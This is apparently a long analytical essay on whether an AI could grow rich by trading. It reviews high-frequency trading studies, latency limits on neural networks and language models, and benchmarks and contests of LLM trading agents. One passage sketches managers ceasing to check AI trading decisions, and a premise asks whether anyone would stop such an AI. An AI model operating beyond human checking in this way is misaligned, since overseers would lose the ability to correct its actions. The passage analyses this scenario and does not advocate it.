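Baron and colleagues found that faster firms earned more mainly because they traded more. They found no dependable link between a firm's speed rank and its revenue per krona traded. In their adjusted estimates, a firm outside the top five traded about 198 million kronor a day, one in the top five 399 million, and the fastest 680 million. The fastest firm thus traded 3.4 times as much as one outside the top five, which accounts for most of its nearly fivefold advantage in revenue.

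Fast firms had a slight edge in timing. Ten seconds after a slow firm took an offer, the price had moved about 4.0 basis points in its favour, compared with about 4.6 for a firm in the top five. The top five also did about half a basis point better on the offers they posted, presumably because they could withdraw more of them in time. But any advantage that lasted to the end of the day was too small to show up reliably in revenue per krona.

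If a firm already wins 80% of the opportunities of a certain kind, a faster AI could increase the firm's income from them by at most a quarter, because only the remaining 20% are left to win.

### Two experiments in Stockholm

Firms that make a lot of money can afford faster equipment, so high revenue might be the cause of their speed rather than the result. To test this, Baron and colleagues used two dates, in March 2011 and September 2012, when the Stockholm exchange began selling a faster connection to firms that rented space beside its computers. Not every firm bought each upgrade immediately, so some moved up the speed ranking and others moved down.

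The researchers compared each firm's results in the last full month before the upgrade with the second full month after it, which gave the firms time to get used to the new connection. Three firms had moved up and four had moved down:

| Average per firm and day | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, firms that moved up (kronor) | 9,537 | 52,770 |
| Revenue, firms that moved down (kronor) | 31,557 | 32,811 |
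| Trading, firms that moved up (million kronor) | 416 | 537 |
| Trading, firms that moved down (million kronor) | 449 | 398 |

Daily revenue rose by about 42,000 kronor more at the firms that moved up than at those that moved down. The difference in revenue per krona traded was again not statistically significant.

Seven cases are very few, and Baron and colleagues call the result "suggestive". The firms also chose whether to upgrade, so one that was about to expand in Stockholm might have bought the faster connection and improved its trading programs in the same month. And the three winners started with unusually low revenue for the amount they traded, so part of the jump may be recovery from a bad spell. Still, the experiment shows that a firm could overtake its rivals within two months by buying something the exchange sold openly.

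### When it rains in Ohio

Weather provides a cleaner experiment because trading firms can't choose it. News from the futures market in Chicago used to reach the stock exchanges near New York through fibre-optic cable. From late 2010, some firms sent it by microwave along chains of towers, which was about 30% faster. Only a small group had access in 2011 and 2012, partly because the US communications regulator restricted the number of licences. But heavy rain or snow interrupts microwaves, so in bad weather the fast firms had to use the cable like everyone else.

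Shkilko and Sokolov (2016), in *Every cloud has a silver lining*, combined 15-minute readings from 83 weather stations along the route with data on trades in exchange-traded funds. When it rained, prices in New York responded to Chicago about two milliseconds later, which matches the difference in travel time between the two routes. Market makers also lost less to better-informed traders. In the final version (Shkilko and Sokolov, 2020), these losses fell by up to 6.7% and trading costs by up to 5.2%. To check that gloomy weather was not simply slowing down traders in the two cities, Shkilko and Sokolov repeated the test using only rain in Ohio, which all the networks cross but where relatively few financial firms have offices.

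Shkilko and Sokolov's study of rain is good evidence that faster traders take money from market makers, who then recover it from investors. The study doesn't measure how much the firms with microwave links earned, because its data didn't include the traders' names.

The lead did not last, because in the winter of 2012–13 one microwave company began selling the latest prices over its network to any subscriber. Trading costs fell again, this time whatever the weather. Harts, the lobbyist who called widespread latency arbitrage a myth, took this as proof that the spread of high-frequency tools had removed the harmful differences in speed.

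Harts has a point about this particular lead, and a very long lead is probably worth more than a narrow one. The result is evidence against the view that only rank matters, because shrinking the leader's advantage from two milliseconds to a few microseconds made a difference. A market maker that relies on cable loses every race against microwaves, while one that subscribes to the fast prices can sometimes withdraw its offer in time. A long lead also gives other companies a stronger reason to sell the same speed to everyone else, which took them about two years in this case.

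### What happens to newcomers

In Stockholm, the concentration of revenue barely changed as faster equipment spread. Baron and colleagues measured it with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of the firms' shares. The index is 1 if one firm has all the revenue and 0.25 if four firms have equal shares. It was 0.35 in the first half of 2010 and 0.34 in the second half of 2014, with no clear trend in between. These figures are averages of daily values, which partly reflect one-day luck, so they overstate concentration over a whole year. But luck does not explain the ranking, since firms that earned more than their rivals in one month tended to do so in the next.

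The speed race didn't use up all the money firms made from trading. Baron and colleagues examined the public accounts of five trading firms, including Virtu, and found that they kept between 27% and 65% of their trading revenue after fees, data, equipment and interest. The list of costs doesn't include pay, so the final profit was presumably smaller. In the model of Cramton and colleagues, by contrast, firms keep joining the race until equipment costs use up all the money to be won.

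Newcomers to a stock lost money at first. An established firm earned about 1,430 kronor a day in each stock it traded, while a newcomer lost about 470 a day in its first month and about 1,600 a day in its second. By the third month it was making money. Newcomers were also slower than established firms, and in their first month they were nearly four times as likely to stop trading the stock on any given day, though the chance was still only 0.2%. The early losses are more surprising because a newcomer may be an experienced firm that has just started trading one more company's shares.

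The same pattern appears in a much bigger market. *Risk and Return in High Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko, 2014) studied the E-mini, the main future on the S&P 500, from August 2010 to August 2012. The E-mini trades only in Chicago, so the US futures regulator's records cover every trade. The study classed 85 traders as high-frequency because they traded at least 5,000 contracts a day, each worth about $50,000, and ended the day holding almost nothing.

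The median trader had an alpha of 22.02% a year and a Sharpe ratio (average return above the safe interest rate, divided by the variability of returns) of 4.3, compared with a long-run ratio of about 0.3 for the US stock market. Baron and colleagues calculated returns as if a trader had to put up the full value of its largest position. The exchange required only about a tenth of that, so the return on the cash needed was probably several times higher. But the positions were small. A trader whose largest position is 300 contracts would have to put up $15 million by this measure, and an alpha of 22% on that is $3.3 million a year.

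The median Sharpe ratio in Stockholm was much lower, at 1.6. Part of the difference may come from how firms were selected, since the Chicago figures cover only heavy traders that stayed for at least three months, and many failing firms would have left by then.

In Chicago, too, a few high-frequency traders earned far more than the rest. Traders that mostly took other people's offers had an average alpha of 91%, compared with 23% for those that mostly posted offers. In August 2010, the takers made about 44% of their short-term profits from other high-frequency traders. Concentration did not fall over the two years, and it rose considerably among traders that mostly posted offers.

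It seems to be easier for newcomers to join the market makers than the snipers. Established takers earned about 0.67% a day on the same cautious measure of capital, while new ones lost 0.08% a day in their first month and earned 0.41% a day by their third. The new takers were also much more likely to quit. In their first two months, new traders that mostly posted offers did about as well as established ones.

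Established traders may do better because they have learned something that newcomers have not, or because the bad traders have left. Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko (2012) raise both possibilities in an earlier draft, *The Trading Profits of High Frequency Traders*. The second is more encouraging for a newcomer that is better than the others, because it would not need a long time to learn. Either way, the average newcomer's results are a poor guide to how an exceptionally capable AI would do.

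### Why Virtu almost never had a losing day

Virtu Financial, a high-frequency trading firm, lost money on only one of 1,278 trading days between January 2009 and February 2014, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2014) it filed before selling shares to the public. Fortune (2015) reported that Virtu had meant this to show how profitable it was, but that critics took it as a sign that high-speed traders have unfair advantages.

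The record is less mysterious than it looks. Suppose a firm gains $1 on 51% of its trades and loses $1 on the other 49%, and that each result is independent of the others. With 10,000 trades a day, it expects 5,100 wins and needs at least 5,000 to avoid a loss. The number of wins varies from day to day with a standard deviation of

√(10,000 × 0.51 × 0.49) ≈ 50

A losing day therefore requires a result two standard deviations below average, which happens about 2% of the time. If the firm makes ten times as many trades, its expected gain grows tenfold, but the random variation grows only by a factor of √10, or about 3.2:

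| Trades per day | Average gain | Chance of a losing day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $2 | 38% |
| 1,000 | $20 | 25% |
| 10,000 | $200 | 2% |
| 100,000 | $2,000 | less than one in a billion |

Virtu was making about 3.2 million trades a day in early 2014, and 49.6% of them were not profitable. If those trades had been independent and equally large, it would almost never have had a losing day. But trades are not independent, because one piece of news can move hundreds of prices at once. Virtu's single losing day seems to have come from a similar kind of problem, one that does not average out over many small trades. Bloomberg, in an article quoted in the forum thread *Virtu Never Loses (Well, Almost Never)*, reported that Virtu had missed a special dividend on one stock, which caused an error in its model and cost it more than a million dollars.

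An almost unbroken run of winning days is evidence that a firm has a small, real advantage and uses it many times, not that its profits are enormous. On about four days out of five, Virtu made between $1 million and $2 million, after direct trading costs, from shares, currencies, commodities and bonds around the world. It made more than $5 million on only two of the 1,278 days.

### A larger share of the same money

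In the Swedish data, the high-frequency firms tripled their trading in the 25 stocks over five years of competition, from about 1.6 billion kronor a day in the first half of 2010 to 4.9 billion in the second half of 2014. Their revenue per million kronor traded fell from 100 kronor to 44. Total revenue fluctuated, averaging only about 258,000 kronor a day, or roughly $8 million a year for all the firms together. In the E-mini, where around $200 billion of contracts changed hands each day, the high-frequency traders together earned about $1 million a day.

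A new firm that became the fastest in Stockholm could probably have taken most of the leader's income, and might have kept it for years. The leader's income, at a quarter of all high-frequency traders' revenue, would have been about $2 million a year. Becoming even faster would have added very little unless the firm also took business from the second, third and fourth fastest. Even if it had driven out every other high-frequency trader and kept all their revenue, it would have earned $8 million a year from trading shares in 25 of Sweden's largest companies.

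## Does greater intelligence help when trades are decided in microseconds?

Being faster brought the firms in Stockholm more trades but didn't make the trades better. A superhuman AI's advantage would presumably be better decisions rather than speed. Whether the evidence from high-frequency trading applies to such an AI depends on how much a program can work out before the opportunity is gone.

### How close the leaders are to the speed of light

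The New York exchanges keep their computers in New Jersey, where prices in April 2010 took at least 7.25 milliseconds to respond to a price change in Chicago. Laughlin, Aguirre and Grundfest (2012), in *Information Transmission between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York*, traced how this delay shrank. A straighter fibre-optic cable cut it to about 6.65 milliseconds later that year. Microwave links then cut it to between 4.2 and 5.2 milliseconds, because cables take detours and light travels about a third more slowly through glass than through air. Light would take 3.93 milliseconds to cover the distance through air in a straight line. Laughlin and colleagues estimated that the new cable and microwave links cost more than $500 million, including five years of running costs.

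By 2020 there was very little left to gain. Bhattacherjee, Aqeel and colleagues (2020), in *A Bird's Eye View of the World's Fastest Networks*, worked out the paths of the microwave networks from their radio licences. On a route where light needs 3.955 milliseconds, they estimated that the fastest network took 3.96171, with the runner-up 0.4 microseconds behind. (The estimates leave out delays inside the radios, so the true order may differ.)

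An AI that found a perfect line of towers would therefore save about 7 microseconds, which could be enough to win most races on this route. But nobody can now gain a two-millisecond lead like the first microwave firms did.

Firms with computers beside the exchange's own have even less room to improve. Deutsche Börse's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025) reports that the equipment at its futures exchange, Eurex, accounts for 2,787 nanoseconds of every response to a price update. In the most active products, about ten firms respond within 2,830 nanoseconds, so their own machines add at most 43. An infinitely fast computer would therefore shorten the total by at most 1.5%. Deutsche Börse also matches the lengths of the firms' cables to within 35 centimetres, which limits the head start from a shorter cable to 1.75 nanoseconds.

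The fastest firms start sending an order as soon as a price update begins to arrive, before they have read it. The update arrives bit by bit, and the price and quantity can come up to 100 nanoseconds after the first bit. If the update turns out not to interest them, the firms change the address on the outgoing order so that the exchange's network discards it.

### What fits into a few microseconds

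STAC (2024), a company that tests trading technology, timed a specialised chip that began sending an order 13.9 nanoseconds after receiving the last bit of data it needed. But this kind of test involves "essentially no trading logic", according to STAC's report on an earlier round (STAC, 2020).

Even a small neural network takes far longer. Supermicro (2026), a server maker, reports that the smallest of three networks took just under 2 microseconds on a chip with reconfigurable circuits, and the largest, about 200 times as big, took just under 8. NVIDIA's *Achieving Single-Digit Microsecond Latency Inference for Capital Markets* gives 4.6 to 15.8 microseconds for the same networks on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI. NVIDIA's times exclude calculations that the machine can do before the new data arrives.

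Language models are many thousands of times slower. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* lists how long each model takes to begin its answer. The quickest takes 0.19 seconds, and Claude Fable 5.2 on its highest setting, which ranks first for intelligence, takes 198 seconds. Most of that time is probably spent on reasoning. But when Epoch AI switched reasoning off and asked for a one-word reply to a long prompt, GPT-6 Sol still took 1.32 seconds. Running a model locally removes the internet delay. In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran several small models locally, and the fastest took 142 milliseconds to choose a move in a video game.

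| Step | Time | Distance light travels meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sends an order, with no trading logic | 13.9 nanoseconds | 4 metres |
| Small neural network | 2 microseconds | 600 metres |
| Network about 200 times as large | 8 microseconds | 2.4 kilometres |
| Best microwave link, Chicago to New Jersey | 3.96 milliseconds | 1,190 kilometres |
| Small language model, run locally | 142 milliseconds | once around the Earth |
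| GPT-6 Sol, reasoning off | 1.32 seconds | to the Moon |
| Claude Fable 5.2, highest setting | 198 seconds | 40% of the way to the Sun |

The main reason for the gap is size. A language model normally has to use billions of stored numbers, called weights, to produce each token (a word or part of a word). If a chip can read two trillion bytes a second from its memory, reading 1.5 billion one-byte weights takes 750 microseconds per token, much longer than a typical London race. The small networks avoid this delay because their weights fit inside the processor. The largest network in NVIDIA's demonstration has 16.7 million weights and fills almost an entire GPU, whereas Alibaba's Qwen3.8 has 2.4 trillion weights.

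Faster chips will speed up language models, but they will also speed up the small programs that those models would have to beat. Greater intelligence also helps little in a race to trade at an out-of-date price, because every firm in the race already knows the new price.

Kang and colleagues tested the trade-off between speed and quality in a simulated market. When a price gap appeared, each language model decided whether to trade, and slower models got worse prices:

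| Model | Response time (milliseconds) | Return in one day |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion weights, uncompressed | 1,302 | +17.2% |
| 14 billion, lightly compressed | 713 | +26.5% |
| 14 billion, more compressed | 623 | +12.9% |
| 7 billion, compressed | 386 | −7.3% |

Some compression helped the larger model by making it faster, but further compression made its decisions worse. The 7-billion-weight model was much faster but lost money.

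The returns mean little because the test used one day of second-by-second prices for two shares, and the models did not have to compete with ordinary high-frequency programs. Kang and colleagues note that other traders would shrink such gaps within milliseconds, before any of these models had responded.

### Doing the thinking in advance

A more intelligent system can still help a fast trader by working ahead of time. It could design better chips, shorten the code or find better sites for towers. Physical limits keep these speed gains small, but even a small gain is enough to move a firm up the speed ranking. There is more room to improve the forecasts that a firm can compute in the same few microseconds. The system that Supermicro describes now runs the smallest network in just under 2 microseconds. STAC reported about 5.1 microseconds for an earlier version.

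Firms can also train a large model and run a small one. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of LLM trading agents, describes this method, called distillation. The large model might spend a weekend making forecasts for millions of past moments in the order book. Firms then train a small network to closely match those forecasts, and only the small network trades. It keeps much, but not all, of the large model's accuracy. The survey also describes systems in which a fast program handles routine decisions and passes difficult ones to a slower model.

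Or the slow model could write the fast program's instructions. Every minute, for example, it could update a list of rules such as "if the S&P 500 future rises by two ticks, buy the fund at anything up to $500.08". The chip running the program would only have to check whether the future had risen.

Better forecasting may partly replace speed. Laughlin and colleagues found that some activity in New Jersey matched price changes in Chicago before a signal traveling at the speed of light could have made the trip. Programs may have started to predict Chicago's prices a few milliseconds ahead, but firms may instead have been sending orders to both places at a prearranged time, and the study doesn't establish which explanation is right.

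Over longer periods, thinking time hardly matters. A model that takes 198 seconds to forecast tomorrow's closing price uses less than 1% of a trading day.

### What trading firms do with AI

Trading firms are spending heavily on AI. *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked* (McMurray) collects what the firms say on their own websites. The British firm XTX Markets claims "over 25,000 GPUs", and the American firm Jane Street claims "tens of thousands". Hudson River Trading describes its computing clusters as "larger than most national labs". These statements are partly recruitment advertising, but the firms have also signed very large contracts. Hudson River has a multi-billion-dollar deal with the cloud company CoreWeave for trading research and machine learning, according to *Hudson River Trading Expands Partnership With CoreWeave For Advanced AI Infrastructure* (Faridi,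 2026).

Jane Street has agreed to pay another cloud company, Crusoe, about $13 billion over five years for chips to train and run AI models, according to ServerNews' *Crusoe заключила крупнейшую за свою историю облачную сделку с Jane Street* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. That is about $2.6 billion a year, more than half the estimated value of all latency arbitrage in the world's stock markets in 2018. Jane Street is very unlikely to be spending this much just to win speed races.

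Jane Street seems to want better predictions over longer periods. Drawing on Bloomberg, 杨 reported in *报道：Jane Street拟自建数据中心以应对算力短缺* that the firm was looking for another 100 to 200 megawatts of data-centre capacity, partly to train models that predict prices. It holds some positions for hours or weeks and is moving towards longer holding periods. Ron Minsky, who co-heads its technology group, said that a shortage of computing power was holding back many new ideas, and that the firm expected to go from tens of thousands of GPUs to hundreds of thousands.

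Supermicro likewise recommends that its customers use GPUs and large models to find new trading signals and to trade at medium speed, and use reconfigurable chips with small models for high-frequency trading.

### From milliseconds to days

Some people expect machines to take over slower trading in the same way. Nobody can check an order in the millisecond a program takes to send it, so people already let fast programs trade without approving each order. As AI gets better, they may have to stop approving slower decisions too. If an AI produces a plan in ten seconds and a manager needs an hour to check it, the manager can either make the AI wait or stop checking. Firms that stop checking will be faster, and managers might eventually give the AI no instruction except to make money.

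This account of who will make the decisions is plausible, but the AI won't necessarily earn profits as steady as high-frequency traders' when it trades over longer horizons. A firm that wins 51% of its bets loses money on only about 2% of days if it makes 10,000 bets a day. If it holds each position for a day and can find only 500 independent bets, it loses money on about a third of days. It would have to win about 54.5% of those bets to bring that back down to 2%. In practice it would need to win even more, because shares held for a whole day tend to rise and fall together, which makes the bets less independent.

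Good forecasts are also harder to recognise. Suppose an AI tests 1,000 useless trading signals on past prices and accepts any whose average profit is more than twice its standard error. About 23 will pass by luck. If it tests a million, about 23,000 will pass. A stricter test removes most of these, but it also rejects weak but real signals. More computing power lets a firm test more signals, but it doesn't produce more market history to test them on.

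Chris Taylor, a partner at a London trading firm, described this problem in Hedgeweek's *No, AI isn't lowering the barrier to entry for quant hedge funds*. He said signals developed with AI can "massively boost" a strategy in historical simulations but add much less in live trading, even when researchers take strict precautions. He also thought AI was bad at coming up with trading ideas, because its training data contains little good research and a lot of bad research. Amadeo Alentorn of Jupiter Asset Management stressed his firm's 20 years of data on its own trading, which newcomers cannot buy.

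Both men work for established firms, which have an interest in saying that newcomers can't catch up. Taylor's point about ideas concerns current systems, so a much better AI might not have this weakness, though the lack of market history would be harder to overcome.

A correct forecast can also earn much more over longer horizons. For example, the takeover trader who understands competition law better expects to make 50 cents on a $59 share, or about 85 basis points, while the average London race earned 1.66 basis points. But that trader may have to wait months for the result, and loses $9 a share if the deal fails.

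### What carries over to the argument for rapid enrichment

The first premise was that an AI predicts prices, or reacts to events, better than other traders do. High-frequency trading shows that machines react better than people and that the fastest machines can earn more than their rivals for years. It is much weaker evidence about prediction, because the fast firms made their money largely by reacting early and trading often. The records from London and Stockholm hardly cover what an AI could do if it predicted prices a week ahead.

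The second premise, that the AI can keep reinvesting at about the same rate of return, fails for latency arbitrage because the total profit available is limited. Slower strategies have their own limits, but we can't determine them from these records. The evidence is mixed on whether rivals can copy the AI in time. Revenue in Stockholm remained about equally concentrated for five years, but the first microwave firms kept their large lead for only about two years.

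A little evidence bears on the fourth premise, that nobody stops the AI. Mosaic took its dispute with Eurex to court, objecting that some competitors sent orders before the news had fully arrived. The court rejected the case on procedural grounds, but Eurex then announced a change to its network for 20 April 2026. Global Trading's *Eurex's frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say* reports that, according to people familiar with the matter, the change would in effect ban the practice. An exchange can remove an advantage of a few nanoseconds by changing its equipment, but that would not stop a trader who is better at predicting next week's prices.

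## How well do today's AI agents trade?

The most careful tests have found no sign that general-purpose large language models (LLMs) working from public prices and news pick investments better than chance. Several LLM trading agents have beaten an index for a few weeks or months. LLMs are too slow to win speed races on an exchange, but they have time to read the evening's news before the market opens the next morning. Tests of LLM agents are therefore a natural place to look for evidence that AI can predict next week's prices.

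### How an agent places a trade

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) describes a typical LLM trading agent. After the market closes, a program collects prices, measures of recent trends and the latest headlines, and puts them into a prompt along with the agent's cash and current holdings. The model replies with a list of orders, such as putting 5% of the money into one stock and selling half of another. The program sends the orders to a broker or, in a test, to a simulator. More elaborate agents keep notes, search the web or split the work among several copies of the model, which act as analyst, trader and risk manager.

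Ordinary investors can already use such systems. In August 2026 the German bank Scalable Capital opened its platform to assistants including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, as Hong (2026) reported in *A major German bank just let Claude and ChatGPT trade for customers*. The customer still has to approve each trade.

### Why a good return can mislead

Many tests are backtests, which replay past prices and let the agent trade as if they were new. A common mistake is to show the agent news too early. Suppose a company's shares close at $100 at 4:00 pm, and the company announces excellent results at 4:05 pm. The shares open at $104 the next morning and end that day at $103.90. A backtest that matches headlines to prices by date pairs the announcement with the $100 closing price, so the agent seems to buy at $100 and gain 3.9%. Someone who bought when the market reopened would have paid $104 and lost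 0.1%.

Wang measured this error with a simple rule. It buys a stock for one day after a headline reports that the company beat profit forecasts or raised its outlook. After a miss or a cut, it sells the stock short, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. These are the results on data from 2026, with a last column that assumes $10,000 in every trade:

| How the backtest matches headlines to prices | Trades | Average per trade | Total |
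|---|---|---|---|
| By date, trading from one close to the next | 444 | +32.0 basis points | +$14,208 |
| By minute of publication, trading from the next open | 458 | −6.7 basis points | −$3,069 |

The difference comes from 178 headlines that appeared after the market had closed. Trades on them earned 103.0 basis points each on average with the wrong timing, or about $18,300 in total, but lost an average of 8.3 basis points with the right timing. The $18,300 gain is more than the rule's entire profit, so its other trades lost money overall even in the flawed backtest.

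A model may also remember the test period from its training data. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always giving the more common answer. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation. For windows after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25.

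Any agent that holds shares looks skilled when the market rises, and the choice of shares can exaggerate this. Wang's agents trade shares in 56 of today's largest US companies, but nobody in 2020 knew which companies would be among the largest six years later. Holding equal amounts of all 56 in 2020 would have returned 40.1%, compared with 17.2% for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500.

Luck also affects the results. Language models choose their answers partly at random, so the same model can trade the same period differently each time. Two runs that differed only in this randomness ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026), a review of 18 studies, adds that a study's conclusion can depend on how it treats trading costs.

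### The rta-bench-1 benchmark

Wang's November 2026 benchmark, rta-bench-1, was an attempt to deal with all these problems at once. It shows agents each headline only after the minute it was published, and carries out their orders at the next day's opening price, with trading costs. Each agent starts with $100,000, makes decisions every fifth trading day and can hold up to ten stocks. Agents trade each period either with real names or blind, in which case the program replaces company names with codes and dates with day numbers, and rescales the prices.

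To check for leaks of future data, Wang replaced all prices and headlines after a certain day with random ones, and confirmed that nothing the agent had seen up to that day changed. When Wang planted 48 leaks, the check caught all of them, as long as it tested the days on which the agents made decisions.

The three periods were a rising market (January to November 2026), a slow decline (2022) and a crash with a quick recovery (2020). The six models were small or mid-sized, from Llama 3.2 3B, which can run on a laptop, to Claude Sonnet 4.6. None was a flagship. Their average returns in the blind runs were:

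| | 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8% | −3.7% | +0.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3% | −8.4% | +13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2% | −5.3% | +16.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1% | +0.4% | +25.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4% | +1.4% | +7.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% | −1.6% | +10.6% |
| SPY | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |
| Trend-following rule | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |

All six models did much better than SPY in 2022, but mainly because they kept more than half their money out of shares. In 2020 they got the timing badly wrong. They had 69% of their money in shares when the market peaked in February and 14% when it hit bottom in March. At the end of June, after most of the recovery, they still had only 42% in shares.

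The trend-following rule is a textbook method that compares a stock's recent average price with its longer-term average. It made more than every agent in 2026 and 2020, but five of the six models beat it in 2022. It was also the best of five simple rules Wang tried, and an investor would have needed to pick it in advance. The other four rules made between −6.5% and 4.9% in 2026, and four of the models beat all of them that year.

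Wang then separated each run's return into alpha, the part that might reflect skill, and the part due to factor exposure (to the market as a whole, small companies, growth stocks and recent winners). Factor exposure accounted for 78% of the return in the median run. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, but that alone is weak evidence, because a single run of this length would need an alpha of about 14% a year to reach significance. The average alpha over all the runs is a stronger test. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to +0.1%, so any skill these agents had in common was probably very small.

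The agents' individual decisions also show little evidence of skill. Wang compared each of their 9,101 purchases and sales with the same decision about a random stock from the same sector on the same day, and repeated this 1,000 times. An agent without skill would rank at the 50th percentile of these random choices on average, and the actual agents ranked at the 54th. Seven runs were in the top 5% and six in the bottom 5%, while chance alone would put four or five in each.

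### Reading the news without profiting from it

The five models that traded more than a few times all preferred stocks with good news, but the news score in their prompts was almost uncorrelated with the next week's returns (rank correlation 0.004). When Wang took the headlines away from two of the models, their returns fell by 0.3 points on average, well within the margin of error. Giving them headlines about the wrong companies made no measurable difference either.

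The agents read the news correctly. They were particularly likely to buy after good earnings reports and forecasts, which do move prices, but much of the movement was over by the time they could trade. Wang looked at ten heavily covered stocks in 2026. After earnings news outside regular trading hours, these stocks moved 1.64% relative to SPY in the direction of the news by the end of the next trading day, and 0.68 percentage points of that came within about an hour. The remaining movement varied too much to distinguish from zero. A much faster agent might catch the early part of the move, but it would be competing with high-frequency firms.

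When GPT-5.6 Luna scored the tone of news headlines, its scores had a small but statistically significant correlation of 0.021 with the stocks' returns the next day. Trading on these scores would have meant replacing 82% of the chosen stocks every day, and a cost of 2.7 basis points per purchase or sale would have wiped out the gain.

Other academic work is more encouraging. *The Market Is the Reward* (2026) cites research by Lopez-Lira and Tang in which information that language models extracted from financial news predicted later returns. Wang describes a similar finding from headlines published after the model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorized the outcomes. The effect was larger for small companies, whose share prices react more slowly to news. Because rta-bench-1 includes only very large companies, it could easily miss such an advantage. However, a large trader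 in small companies' shares would soon push prices against itself.

### What happened when customers used agents

DX Terminal Pro was a 21-day tournament in February and March 2026 in which people gave AI agents real cryptocurrency to trade 12 memecoins, tokens with little purpose beyond speculation. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 3,505 accounts, which all used the same model, Qwen3-235B. The median account lost about half its money, and only 16.2% of accounts made a profit. As a group, the owners withdrew 92% of what they had deposited, so some accounts must have done far better than the median.

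Any trader would have struggled in these conditions. Swapping one token for another cost 2.3%, so buying a token and selling it again at the same price lost about 4.5%. The organisers also regularly eliminated the weakest token. On one day, 1,544 agents bought the same token within an hour. Copies of one model had found the same supposed opportunity and bid against each other for it.

The same company's next system ran from June to August 2026. Most of its accounts were paper accounts, which use pretend money and real prices. The agents traded perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of an asset and never expire. By late July they had lost about $217,000, or $148,000 before fees. Over four days in August, 41% of their trades made money, compared with 50% for a sample of human traders on the same exchange. The human sample came from a leaderboard, so it may overstate how well human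 traders do. The paper accounts also made the agents' results look better, because they left out the effect of orders on the price and the cost of holding a position.

The agents' median leverage (the size of a position divided by the trader's own money behind it) was five, so a 20% move in the wrong direction would wipe out that money. Median leverage was the same in calm and volatile markets because it depended mostly on a risk slider set by the customer. The exchange had to close only 3.2% of positions because their losses had grown too large, but these accounted for 74% of all the money lost on losing trades. The agents' choices also depended on which assets the program displayed. It listed the three that had risen most, and the agents chose the third about 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not listed.

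A better model might not have helped. Barton and colleagues gave several frontier models 416 situations from the live system and found no statistically significant difference in the quality of their decisions. This is one of the few direct comparisons relevant to whether greater intelligence improves trading, though it covers only crypto positions that typically last a couple of hours.

### Live contests in shares and crypto

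In a live contest, models cannot already know future prices, but the contest is usually short and cannot be repeated. In *AI-Trader*, Fan, Yang and colleagues (2025) let six models search for their own information and trade in three markets. In another contest, Alpha Arena, the lab nof1 gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade crypto. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances.

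| Contest | Benchmark | Best model | Worst model | Models ahead of benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Trader, US shares, Oct–Nov 2025 | +1.9% | +9.6% | −0.1% | 3 of 6 |
| AI-Trader, Chinese shares, Oct–Nov 2025 | +1.7% | +1.3% | −3.9% | 0 of 6 |
| AI-Trader, crypto, two weeks in Nov 2025 | −14.3% | −12.2% | −18.6% | 1 of 6 |
| Alpha Arena, crypto, Oct–Nov 2025 | 0% (cash) | +22.3% | −58.7% | 2 of 6 |

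Five weeks of trading is too short to establish Fan and colleagues' view that highly liquid markets like the American one are easier for agents to beat. MiniMax-M2, the winner in US shares, beat the benchmark by 7.7 points. Its volatility was about 25% a year, so a typical swing in its returns over 28 trading days was roughly 8.5 points, which is more than its lead.

In Alpha Arena, the six models together turned $60,000 into about $42,300. GPT-5 did worst, losing 59% according to ForkLog and 63% according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto*. In a later round with US technology shares, only Grok 4.2 made a profit, according to 80eight's *AI trading engines keep up their losing streak* (2026).

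*Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports a seven-week contest in trading US shares with simulated money, which ended in January 2026. DeepSeek-V3 returned 14.2%, while SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, returned 4.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, which scored higher on general tests of ability, returned 0.7% and −1.0%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that general ability doesn't carry over to trading, but one contest is limited evidence for that. Two funds run by well-known human investors returned about 10% and 8% in the same weeks, so beating the index by a wide margin was not especially rare.

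DeepSeek's models are the most likely in these contests to have real skill. They came first here, first in AI-Trader's crypto market, and second in both its US market and Alpha Arena. But all four results date from the same few months, and a single trading style that happened to suit the markets then could explain them all. In Chinese shares over the same period, DeepSeek lost 1.2% while the index rose.

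### Options

An option is a contract that gives its owner the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price until a certain date. To trade options well, an agent has to judge how much a price will move and when, as well as in which direction. *LiveOption* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) had eight models trade options in a replay of the 2025 market.

In one task, the models used options to protect a portfolio of shares. All eight earned 3 to 14 percentage points less than the unprotected portfolio, but seven reduced its largest fall. Insurance normally costs money, so the lower returns don't necessarily mean the models traded badly. The results of the other tasks are harder to excuse. When the models bet on companies' earnings announcements, every model's median result was a loss. GPT-5.6 Terra had an average gain of 0.40%, but this seems to have come from a few lucky bets.

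Three models made small average gains trading options that expire the same day, but only with an assumed trading cost of a hundredth of a cent per contract. At half a cent, the cost implied by the actual spread, all three gains disappeared.

### Prediction markets

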